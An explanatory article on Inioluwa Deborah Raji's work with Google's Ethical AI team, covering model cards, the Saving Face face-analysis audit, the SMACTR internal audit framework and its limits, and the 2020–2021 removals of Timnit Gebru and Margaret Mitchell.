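# Inioluwa Deborah Raji on Google's Ethical AI Team and the Firing of Timnit Gebru

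## Raji's student placement with Google's Ethical AI team, 2018 to 2019

Inioluwa Deborah Raji is a computer scientist who studies algorithmic auditing, the testing of AI systems against stated standards, often to find out whether a system fails some groups of people more than others. Her CV lists a 2019 degree in engineering science from the University of Toronto and a doctorate begun in 2021 at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Stanford RegLab's *Deb Raji*, she is a visiting fellow at Stanford and will become an assistant professor of computer science there in fall 2027. On her home page, *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*, she connects her technical work to law, particularly consumer protection, product liability and anti-discrimination rules.

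From June 2018 to November 2019, Raji was also a student researcher at Google, working with its Ethical AI team under Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru. Google forced Gebru out on December 2, 2020, about a year after Raji left, following a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Google fired Mitchell the following February.

Raji came to the subject through a job in 2017 at Clarifai, a New York start-up that sold image recognition. She looked through the faces the company used to train its software and saw that more than 80 percent were of white people, and that more than 70 percent of those were men, according to the New York Times reporter Cade Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* Raji has given differing accounts of how Clarifai responded. In February 2019 she told U of T Engineering, her faculty's news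 service, that the company had noticed the problem and "was very explicit about addressing" it. Two years later she told the events company RE-WORK that her peers had been indifferent to the finding, and that frustration had led her to write to Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who was measuring bias in commercial face analysis products.

### The team and Raji's place in it

Mitchell founded the Ethical AI team in 2017, after working in Microsoft's research lab. In a profile on Google's blog, she described the job as developing frameworks for how well an AI system serves different people, so that it does not work well for some and consistently badly for others. Gebru, who had recently finished a doctorate at Stanford and had helped start the organization Black in AI, joined and became co-lead. Tom Simonite of WIRED described the group as studying the social and ethical ramifications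 of AI. Colleagues also went to the team for advice, and in an interview on WNYC Studios' *Big Tech's Big AI Blind Spot*, Gebru recalled many people asking about the ethics of large language models. The team was small, with ten members in March 2021, according to Metz.

According to her CV, Raji was a "Student Researcher" whom Google selected for a 12-month research mentorship program that paired her with the team. She was never permanent staff. The dates on the CV cover about a year and a half, longer than the program's nominal length, and she was still an undergraduate for much of that time.

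Raji also had other affiliations throughout the placement. In the summer of 2018 she interned at the MIT Media Lab, where she and Buolamwini audited face analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. From June 2019 to January 2020 she was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a cross-industry organization, where she worked on transparency standards. In October 2019 she became a technology fellow at the AI Now Institute at New York University, so she held three posts at once in the last weeks of the placement.

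The placement gave Raji experience with both internal and external audits, a distinction that runs through her later work. In an internal audit, a developer's own staff check a system, usually before release, and can in principle look at training data, design documents and early test results. In an external audit, people outside the developer check it. They can often only send inputs to the finished product and record the outputs, as Raji and Buolamwini did at MIT, but the developer has no say over what they publish. At Google, Raji worked mostly on the internal side. The Computer History Museum's short biography, *Deborah Raji*, credits her with work on two of the team's projects: model cards, and SMACTR, the five-stage internal audit procedure that Raji, Smart and colleagues later published in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020).

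### Model cards

A model card is a one- to two-page document that accompanies a trained machine learning model and states what the model is for, how well it works and for whom. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. Raji is eighth of the nine authors, just before Gebru, and the only one with an address outside Google.

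They complained that developers released models with little or no documentation, so systematic errors came to light only after the models had harmed someone. They compared this with car safety, where engineers introduced crash-test dummies with female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. They proposed reporting performance separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, which they called intersectional results. A failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors shows why the combinations matter. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, even though the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

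The paper includes an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card credits "researchers at Google and the University of Toronto", presumably including Raji, since she was the only author from Toronto.

| Section of the card | What it covers | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type | Convolutional neural network, version 1, 2018 |
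| Intended use | Purposes, users, uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for judging emotion |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may change performance | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting; tested on gender and age only |
| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test data and the reason for choosing it | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
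| Training data | The same details, where the developer can share them | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and by combination of groups | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Public figures only; no new information inferred |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes |

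The four error rates use the counts of true and false "smiling" labels (TP and FP) and true and false "not smiling" labels (TN and FN). The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling. The false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), is the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling. The false discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP), is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate, FN / (FN + TN), is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

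A model can score the same for two groups on one of these measures and very differently on another. In an invented example, a smile detector labels 10 percent of unsmiling faces as smiling and misses 10 percent of smiles in each of two groups of 1,000 photographs. If half of the first group are smiling, the detector produces 500 "smiling" labels, of which 50 are wrong, a false discovery rate of 10 percent. If a quarter of the second group are smiling, it produces 300, of which 75 are wrong, a rate of 25 percent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all the rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized, because people's interests differ. Someone running a surveillance system may care most about missed detections, while the people under surveillance care about false ones.

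The smile detector's four overall error rates fell between 0.04 and 0.14, but the card's charts show that they varied by group. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, meaning that many of those the model labeled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate than women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might be a poor choice for a diverse audience but acceptable for an app that picks out "fun moments", and that further training on pictures of older men might help.

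The example also shows that a developer can fill in every section of a card and still leave out the failure that outsiders most want to know about. The card lists race and skin type as factors likely to matter, and earlier audits had found large errors associated with them, but it has no results for either because CelebA doesn't label them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the larger problem that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and they named third-party auditing among the tools that should accompany cards. They also allowed companies to withhold proprietary details.

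Model cards spread quickly. Google's profile of Mitchell mentions early adoption by OpenAI and the Partnership on AI. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed some 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, and lists card-writing software and school lessons on the subject. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a model is, includes a model card among its components. Its summary of what a card should cover keeps the "intended uses" and "factors" of the original proposal but includes "evaluation" without mentioning results by group, which had been the point of the proposal. Comparable evidence for 2025 and 2026 is hard to find.

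### "Saving Face" and the ethics of auditing

The other major paper from the placement concerns external audits. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested commercial face analysis products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, then used their own test as a case study in what can go wrong with such tests. Four of the six authors, including Gebru and Mitchell, worked at Google, so most of the team worked for a rival of the companies being audited, one of which had previously employed Raji.

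The test set, CelebSET, held photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 each of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The team picked ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person. In October 2019 they tested the products on five tasks, including guessing a person's gender and guessing their age to within eight years. Earlier public audits had examined Microsoft's and Amazon's gender classification, and both companies had then released updated versions. Nobody had publicly audited Clarifai's gender classification.

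| Company | Earlier public audit of gender classification | Gap between best and worst group, gender | Gap between best and worst group, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 points | 29.47 points |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 points | 29.10 points |
| Clarifai | No | 19.10 points | 11.21 points |

In all six cases the products did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which outsiders have publicly tested them. The gender results fit that explanation well. The age results support it less, because age was the hardest task for all three products and Clarifai, which had not been audited before, had the smallest gap. Raji and colleagues also point out that average ages in the test set ranged from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men. This imbalance makes it hard to tell an effect of age from one of race or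 gender.

They draw five ethical concerns from the exercise. One is scope. A narrow audit puts pressure only on what the auditor targets, and it can lend respectability to a task that does harm even when the product performs it accurately. Their example is gender classification, which leaves out non-binary people and can reinforce stereotypes about everyone else.

Accuracy scores also reveal little about how a company built its product. All three products could identify celebrities, so the team examined whom the companies counted as celebrities. About 75 percent of the names they could match for Clarifai belonged to white people and 8 percent to Black people; for Microsoft the figures were 37 and 21 percent. The accuracy scores would not have shown this, and the team could find it only because Clarifai and Microsoft had made the names available. Amazon did not release its list. Raji and colleagues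 cite studies of tax enforcement in Australia and Malaysia, where companies paid more of what they owed when auditors examined their internal procedures as well as the documents they submitted. They wanted a similar examination of how developers build AI products, with model cards as one possible requirement.

Representation conflicts with privacy because an auditor needs pictures of people from underrepresented groups, and collecting them exposes those people more than others. The source collection contained far fewer pictures of Black celebrities than of white ones, so a picture of a Black celebrity was twice as likely to end up in CelebSET. None of the 80 celebrities in the set had agreed to take part. The team regarded them as effectively unreachable, and an opt-out would have meant little to people who did not know their faces were in the set.

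The fourth difficulty is that auditors have to sort people into crude categories to compare groups. The categories are two genders and an "ethnicity" taken from celebrity fan sites as a stand-in for skin type. A company could even out its results across those categories by improving accuracy only for older darker-skinned men, without helping younger ones.

Naming the companies and explaining the method makes an audit more persuasive, but it also helps companies tune their products to the test. CelebSET came from a public collection that anyone could add to their training data, and the authors thought it inevitable that products would overfit to it. Companies had also begun to make testing harder. IBM took facial recognition out of its public service in September 2019, and Kairos, another vendor, put its own behind an expensive paywall after an audit by Raji and Buolamwini had named it. These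 changes stopped some developers from using flawed products, but large customers might still have been using them, and auditors could no longer easily test them.

Raji and colleagues therefore warned against US bills that would have treated such audits as a kind of safety certificate. They called their own benchmark "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over". They thought audit results could justify halting a deployment but not going ahead with one.

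### What Raji has said about the team's leaders

Raji knew Gebru before the placement. In the transcript of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *2020 Pioneer Awards* (2020), Raji recalls that Gebru "flagged me down at my first machine-learning conference". Gebru dated the meeting to 2017 and said she called Raji over to ask whether she had heard of Black in AI, because there were very few Black people at the conference. They were accepting a joint award with Buolamwini from the digital rights group on October 15, 2020, and Raji said she was proud to stand with both women. Gebru, whom Google forced out seven weeks later, also said that she had often declared she was quitting, without saying what, and that the other two had talked her out of it.

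None of this describes Gebru as a supervisor, and no known statement by Raji from before Gebru's removal describes working under either leader. The closest is a RE-WORK interview from February 2021, two months after the removal. Asked about mentorship at Google and the Partnership on AI, Raji named Karl Martin as her first and most important mentor and thanked others without naming them. She said internal auditing had given her "a better sense of what's going inside of these companies" and of the blind spots in their engineering. Her next project, at the Mozilla Foundation, would examine the obstacles that internal and external auditors each face in holding companies to account.

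## The internal audit framework of 2020 and the limits its authors stated

In January 2020, Raji and colleagues published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which sets out a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems before release. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages. The gap in the title is that developers often struggle to foresee the harm a system will do, and once people are using it, problems may be impossible to trace to their source.

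Raji and Andrew Smart, a Google researcher, contributed equally to the paper. The other seven authors, including Mitchell and Gebru, also worked at Google. The paper lists Raji's affiliation as the Partnership on AI. According to a footnote, she did the work as a fellow there, Google is a partner of the organization, and readers should not take the paper as the official position of the Partnership or any of its partners. VentureBeat nevertheless headlined its article "Google researchers release audit framework to close AI accountability gap."

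AI had no generally accepted ethical standard to audit against, so Raji and colleagues proposed that auditors test each system against the company's own declared AI principles. They acknowledged that critics found such principles vague, but thought the principles could serve as a "North Star" until something better existed. Ordinary quality testing would not be enough, because a system can work reliably and still do harm, just as a power plant can run without interruption while polluting its surroundings. Raji and colleagues wanted audits to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", unlike most AI development.

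They demonstrate the procedure on Company X, an invented consultancy that builds custom AI systems and has adopted five principles: transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a child abuse screening tool similar to some that researchers had already studied in real use. The authors call their procedure "validated", but they describe no trial of it on a real product.

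### The five stages

| Stage | What goes in | Who does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements and a statement of the company's principles | Auditors, using documents from the product team | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Existing records and interviews with staff | Auditors, with engineers and product managers | Map of the people involved, overview of the system, interview findings, first list of possible failures |
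| Artifact collection | Development records, model cards, descriptions of the data | Product team supplies them; auditors check for gaps | Audit checklist |
| Testing | The collected documents and the list of possible failures | Auditors | Test results; ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Test results and the principles from the scoping stage | Auditors and engineers together, with review by leadership | Plan for reducing risks, design history file, summary report |

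During scoping, auditors ask whom the system is likely to affect and how, and look at what happened with similar products elsewhere. They hardly examine the system itself. Raji and colleagues wanted an internal ethics board to review the intended use, together with independent experts and members of marginalized groups, because developers cannot reliably spot their own assumptions. They also suggested asking reviewers whether they might later regret their first assessment. At this stage, the worst outcome for the photo booth looks like an annoyed or excluded customer, while a bad model in the screening tool could contribute to a child's death or the separation of a family.

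Mapping establishes who made which decisions. Auditors interview people close to the development work, because a sensible choice of dataset or model design can cause trouble when combined with other people's choices. They also look for value judgments behind the numbers. If the screening tool raises too many false alarms, it overwhelms staff and may split up families that could have recovered, but if it misses too many real cases, it leaves children in danger. Choosing between these errors is a value judgment that an accuracy score can't settle. Mapping also makes the photo booth look less harmless, because it may fail autistic customers, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and anyone who wants a serious portrait.

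At the third stage, auditors check that the development team has produced all the required documents. If any are missing, the auditors may be able to make the team write them retroactively, or they can write the documents themselves. They rely on model cards and on datasheets, a similar format that Gebru and others had proposed for describing datasets. For the booth, the authors reuse the smile detector's card from the earlier paper and note that someone could misuse the model by treating a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet shows that about 78 percent of the people in the CelebA photographs were 45 or younger, which may help explain why the smile detector did badly on older men.

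In testing, auditors try to provoke the failures they predicted during mapping. They might feed the booth's model altered pictures designed to confuse it. For the screening tool, they would run a range of user profiles and vary details that correlate with race or income, to see whether the model had learned to treat those details as signs of abuse. They then chart the results alongside the company's principles. Both products put privacy at risk, since one uses data about children and the other uses faces. The booth also conflicts with the justice principle because it works less well for some underrepresented groups.

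The last stage produces recommendations. Company X could retrain the booth's model with more pictures of underrepresented people and treat a smile only as a pose, not as a sign of emotion. It could leave the smile trigger off until the customer agrees to it on the screen, and explain how it stores the pictures. With those changes, the booth project can go ahead. The screening tool may stall or be cancelled, because Company X would first have to ask whether anyone should build it and whether its own team could take the necessary precautions.

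All the documents then go into a design history file. Raji and colleagues took this idea from medical device makers, which US law requires to keep auditable records of how they design a product. The file should let a later reader reconstruct the important decisions. The summary report condenses the file.

### Ranking what could go wrong

The list of possible failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, a standard method in safety engineering. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and nuclear power plants. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it to examine ethical risks in large-scale commercial AI.

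Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the method step by step. Smart was one of the authors. Analysts list what each part of a system has to do, then the ways in which it could fail to do it. They score the severity of each failure's effect from 1 to 10, find possible causes and score how likely they are to occur, and then score how likely the existing safeguards are to detect the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number:

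Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Engineers normally give the highest detection score to the failures that are hardest to catch. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in reverse, which would make an easily detected failure look riskier than a hidden one.

Suppose, with invented scores, that the photo booth often ignores an autistic customer's smile. Its scores of 4 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detection multiply to 120. Suppose also that the screening tool sometimes rates a child in danger as safe. This happens less often but is more severe, so it gets 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection. The product is 240, which ranks it first. If the analyst had put its occurrence at 1, it would have scored 80 and ranked below the photo booth's failure.

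SMACTR's own, simpler risk chart combines likelihood and severity to label each risk "high", "mid" or "low", so that likely and dangerous failures come first. Auditors judge severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews, and likelihood from how often the system fails in adversarial testing. That failure rate is only a rough guide to how often the system fails in ordinary use, because testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble.

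Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most liked the structure that FMEA offered, but they had concerns about estimating likelihood. One scientist said that assessors might not know whether a risk was 10 or 90 percent likely. Participants also described obstacles that a scoring method would not remove. Product teams earned credit for launches, some ethics reviews were optional, and assessors sometimes had no power to act on their findings. The interviews suggest that the organizational conditions around an audit matter at least as much as the scoring. However, these were first impressions from people who had no safety engineering expertise and had heard only a five-minute introduction to the method. The study also did not test SMACTR as a whole.

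Raji and colleagues also point out that an engineering team will want to know how much risk is acceptable, such as how close to equal a model's performance across groups has to be. Safety engineers usually set a threshold below which they tolerate a risk. The authors hoped someone could establish similar thresholds for ethics, but did not propose any.

### What insiders can see and whom they work for

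The best argument for internal audits is that employees have access to training data and intermediate versions of the model, which companies often keep from outsiders as trade secrets. They can also trace a bad result to a decision and talk to the people who made it.

Outsiders can lack this access even when a company publishes a lot of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined about 615,000 lines that the social media company X had released from its post recommendation system. They found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer describe SMACTR as assuming cooperative access to documents and engineers, and they liken their list of missing pieces to what its mapping and collection stages would produce without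 that cooperation.

Internal auditors can also act earlier than external ones. External audits usually take place after release, when a system may already have hurt people. An internal audit can lead to changes during development or to a decision to abandon the product. Because internal auditors are employees, they can also recommend changes to how the company develops its other systems. Raji and colleagues still wanted external audits, and they expected the documents from an internal audit to help third parties carry them out.

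Their one-paragraph section on limitations addresses the main weakness, which is that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit". The authors admitted that this makes it hard to stay objective. They warned that audits could become "simply acts of reputation management" and told auditors to keep their own biases and their employer's in mind, advice that depends entirely on the auditor's conscience. They also noted that internal audits have helped control risks in finance, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, but only as one part of a wider system of required checks.

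"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" leaves out how a company should decide which systems to audit. Its procedure is for people who have already decided that an audit is necessary, so it can't help with a product that managers never send for review.

The paper stating these limits, which Mitchell and Gebru co-authored, appeared eleven months before Google forced Gebru out, so its warning about shared interests was not a reaction to that event. The later dispute raised the same problem of employees whose findings might be unwelcome to their employer, although it did not involve a SMACTR audit.

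### Power over the audit

A critical reader can infer further weaknesses from the published procedure, but Raji and colleagues did not list these among its limits.

The company being audited largely sets the standards for its own audit. If Company X had never adopted a privacy principle, its auditors would have had less basis for objecting to the use of children's data. The authors say that external ethical expectations should inform the audit, and their review board would include outsiders. But they give those outsiders no authority to add a principle or to insist on a broader reading of an existing one. The framework also lacks thresholds, so the company can decide for itself what counts as good enough.

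Management also decides what happens after the audit. The auditors present their findings to leadership and the product teams, help write a plan and review it with leadership before deployment, but they have no veto. In the screening tool example, the managers who could cancel the project would lose the client's business by doing so. They don't have to publish the summary report, so outsiders might never learn that the auditors had objected.

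The procedure doesn't cover whom the auditors report to, or what happens to an auditor whose findings anger the people in charge. Other industries have at least a partial answer in internal audit teams that are independent of senior management and report directly to the board of directors. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes this corporate governance meaning of "internal audit" from a looser one, for which he cites Raji and colleagues, that includes any audit an organization carries out on itself. An independent team can also take reports from whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer believes a model is dangerous, and their research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. The engineer could go to the internal auditors, who could take the matter to the board.

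Schuett concedes that under this arrangement senior managers often find informal ways to influence the auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping auditors separate from product and safety teams and making staff who move into auditing wait before they audit controls they helped design. They warn that outsiders may still think the company is "marking one's own homework". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to report assessments of their risk management to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them decide how to structure the audit team.

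SMACTR includes none of these protections. An auditor who recommended canceling the screening tool would have no formal way to bypass the managers who wanted to build it, and those managers might control the auditor's job.

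## The removal of Gebru and Mitchell, and what Raji said about it

Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, a survey of the known risks of large language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of writing to interpret or produce text. Five of the seven authors worked at Google, including Gebru and Mitchell. The other two included Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Raji, who had left the team a year earlier, was not an author.

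The paper concerned technology that Google used in its own business. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, the authors referred throughout to BERT, a Google language model that helped to power many US search results. They worried that such models may repeat what they take in from places like Reddit, where derogatory speech can be common. They also objected to relying on "datasets too large to document", and asked who gains and who loses from these systems. According to VentureBeat's *AI ethics pioneer's exit from Google involved research into risks and inequality*, which drew on a draft, they thought most language technology served "those who already have the most privilege in society". They were also concerned about the carbon emissions from the computing that large models require.

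Their recommendations were mild by comparison. They wanted developers to work with the communities a system would affect and to document training data better, for instance with the datasheets Gebru had helped devise. They also pointed readers to model cards, a format that Raji had worked on as a student and that Google's cloud division had already adopted.

Gebru had some reason to expect that her superiors would accept the topic. She said that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had made one suggestion in her spring 2020 performance review, which was to help colleagues who were developing large language models follow the company's AI principles. She told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she wrote it, and later sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. She told MIT Technology Review that she had chosen people who built such models, used them or studied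 their biases, as well as people who were likely to disagree with her.

### The order to retract

Google employees needed internal approval before submitting a paper for publication. The team sent theirs for review on October 7, 2020 and received approval a day later, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. They then submitted it to a conference on AI fairness scheduled for March.

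On November 19, a week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, called Gebru into a video meeting with a few hours' notice. She told Gebru to retract the paper by November 27 or remove the names of its Google authors. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why.

Simonite reconstructed the next two weeks for WIRED. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru without sending it to her. He did this on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the document contained no specific edits but included complaints that the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak, along with a claim that Google had designed all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems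 the paper described. Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page response in which she asked how she might revise the paper. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or taken the names off it.

Gebru sent two emails on December 1. In the first, she told Kacholia that she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. If Google refused, she would leave after taking time to make sure her departure didn't destabilize her team.

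The second email went to a mailing list called Google Brain Women and Allies, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because no one in charge was accountable for the results. She wrote that women made up about 14 percent of the organization's hires that year and 39 percent of Bengio's, and that he had "zero incentive" to hire them. She described the order to retract her paper as a way of silencing marginalized people. She advised her colleagues to consider outside pressure, and credited the Congressional Black Caucus with getting technology companies to start reporting their diversity figures.

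### A firing or a resignation

Gebru was traveling across the country on December 2 when a member of her team messaged to ask whether she had resigned. Google had cut off her work account. She found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. It rejected Gebru's conditions and said her employment should end sooner than she had proposed. Kacholia also wrote that parts of Gebru's email to the mailing list showed "behavior inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager."

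Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. They agree on most of the facts. Gebru had said she would leave if Google turned down her conditions, and Google turned them down. But she had proposed agreeing on a later date, and Google made her departure immediate and criticized her conduct. An employer that was only accepting a resignation would not have needed to mention the second email. "Fired" is a fair word, although Gebru was the first to raise leaving.

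Dean gave Google's side in an email to staff on December 3. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper "with a day's notice before its deadline", although Google required two weeks, and that the paper had gone to the conference before reviewers could respond. In *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, published in Fortune, Kahn (2020) reported that Dean had said the authors met the two-week requirement, but in the email he clearly accused them of missing it.

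Dean also criticized the paper's content, saying that reviewers from several parts of the company had found it below Google's standard because it "ignored too much relevant research". He said that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent research on reducing it. He added that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors. He presented her departure as her own decision, which he said Google respected.

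The complaint about the deadline is weak. Google Walkout for Real Change, the group behind a 2018 employee protest, published figures from Google's internal reviews showing that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. The group was openly critical of the company, but several researchers also told Bloomberg that Google had not enforced the rule evenly. If so many papers broke the rule, breaking it can't explain why Google ordered this one withdrawn.

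Dean's criticism of the content is harder to dismiss, because a survey that cites 128 sources, as this one did, can still omit important work. According to Simonite, many AI researchers who read the leaked draft found it neither controversial nor especially remarkable, but that doesn't settle whether it was complete. But authors can usually fix such omissions in revision, and Gebru had asked to revise. She told MIT Technology Review, "This is not peer review," and complained that the objections came from people whose names and expertise Google would not disclose.

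Kahn reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (2020) that more than 1,400 people, including nearly 600 Google employees, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru by the morning of December 4. By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 others had signed. The signatories called the dismissal "unprecedented research censorship" and an act of retaliation. According to Alabama Public Radio, several of Gebru's former colleagues also wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to reinstate her and not to retaliate against them for supporting her.

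Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, is still unpublished. Simon & Schuster plans to release it in the United States on February 16, 2027, and Verso plans a British edition for March 2. In its advance description, Verso attributes the firing to the paper alone. In her Mastodon profile, Gebru attributes it both to writing about the dangers of language models and to raising awareness of discrimination at work. In December 2020, she likewise told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think the outcome was "just about this paper".

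### Mitchell's suspension and firing

Mitchell stayed at Google for another eleven weeks. She publicly blamed racism and sexism at the company for Gebru's removal, and she wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept about alleged discrimination. On January 20, 2021, Google said that it had suspended Mitchell and that she had triggered an internal security system. Her union, the Alphabet Workers Union, said it was concerned that Google was retaliating against her for supporting Gebru.

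On February 18, Google announced that Marian Croak, a prominent Black vice president, would lead most of its responsible AI teams. It fired Mitchell the next day. A company spokesman said a review had found several violations of Google's code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell wrote on Twitter that Gebru's firing had created "a domino effect of trauma" and that Google was punishing the team for it, according to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021).

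Mitchell's supporters and Google disagreed more about what material she had copied than about whether she had copied any. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that she had been sending emails between her and Gebru about their experiences of discrimination to a personal storage account and other addresses. Such emails could be evidence of mistreatment and also contain other employees' private information, so both descriptions may be accurate. Google's stated grounds differed from those it gave for Gebru. Nobody at Google accused Mitchell of writing a poor paper, although she had co-written the paper at issue in Gebru's case.

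On the day of the firing, Dean apologized to staff for how he handled Gebru's departure. According to The National's *Google fires another AI researcher despite outcry of staff* (2021), he also promised to grade executives on their progress on diversity and double the human resources staff who worked on keeping employees.

### Raji's comments in December 2020

By this time Raji was a fellow at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and no longer depended on Google for a job. She was not a neutral observer, though, since she had worked with Gebru and had accepted an award with her in October.

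Raji's first known comment was a Twitter post that Kahn quoted on December 3. She wrote that Google now considered it unacceptable for a manager to speak out against censorship. In Raji's view, Gebru had spoken out because she "will risk everything to protect those she has hired to work under her". Raji added that the team was more diverse than any other at Google. In another post, dated December 4 and reproduced by Republic World (2020), she wrote that Gebru had often "stuck her neck out for us" and had made real sacrifices for the Black community.

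The first post contains claims about Gebru's motives and about the team. Gebru's emails partly support the claim about her motives. She asked for time to leave without destabilizing the team and wanted a review process that would have protected its later papers. But her message to the mailing list was mostly about Google's diversity efforts and how managers had treated her, and she didn't present it as a defense of her staff. People who worked with Gebru and Mitchell did describe them to Bloomberg as protective leaders.

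Raji gave no figures to show that the team was Google's most diverse, but Gebru described an unusual effort to recruit widely. The team advertised jobs for social scientists and received 300 applications. Team members read every application themselves because they didn't want recruiters to filter out certain groups, and they eventually hired two people.

Raji told the Washington Post, in comments published on December 3 and quoted by Jezebel, that people outside would have thought, "Timnit's there, so it's evidence that there's an openness." She said that firing Gebru "in such a disrespectful way" suggested that Google's commitment to some of these issues was perhaps "not as legitimate as previously believed."

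Raji is not known to have commented on Mitchell's firing. A week after the firing, Fast Company published a feature by Schwab, *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* (2021). The version in Fast Company's South African edition includes comments from Gebru and two other researchers, Rediet Abebe and Safiya Noble, but none from Raji.

### Testing the argument about Google's openness

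Raji's remarks to the Post were brief. With the unstated step filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. People outside Google took Gebru's presence there as evidence that the company was open to work on ethics and inclusion.
2. Her presence is good evidence of openness only if Google would keep her, and treat her with respect, when her work became inconvenient.
3. Google fired her in a disrespectful way.
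4. Google's commitment to some of these issues was therefore perhaps weaker than people had believed.

Raji left the second step unstated. The word "perhaps" also limited her claim to saying that Google had given people a reason to doubt its commitment, not that the commitment had been fake all along.

Google had encouraged people to make the inference in the first step. According to Bloomberg, it had presented the Ethical AI team for more than three years as an example of how seriously it took the problems its technology raised. In late 2019 Google gave Gebru a diversity award and invited her to represent it at Afrotech, a conference for Black people in technology. Gebru later described the relationship in terms similar to Raji's, saying Google had wanted "the idea of me being at Google, but not the reality".

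The inference was weak long before December 2020, however. Several women had warned Gebru about harassment and bullying at Google before she joined. She had reservations but accepted the job, partly because Mitchell had asked her to be co-lead. Two months after Gebru arrived, Mitchell was ready to quit. In 2020 the team spent months negotiating with lawyers and with Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, before it could study whether Waymo's system detected pedestrians equally well across skin tones. Outsiders saw the awards and publications but very little of this. They could infer less from Gebru's presence than they thought, which supports Raji's conclusion even without the firing.

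However, Google allowed the team to grow, published its research and followed some of its advice. Dean helped Gebru get a promotion in 2020, and she said that some senior people in Google's cloud business had been very supportive. This suggests that support for the team varied between departments and executives, so a single judgment about Google's commitment would hide those differences.

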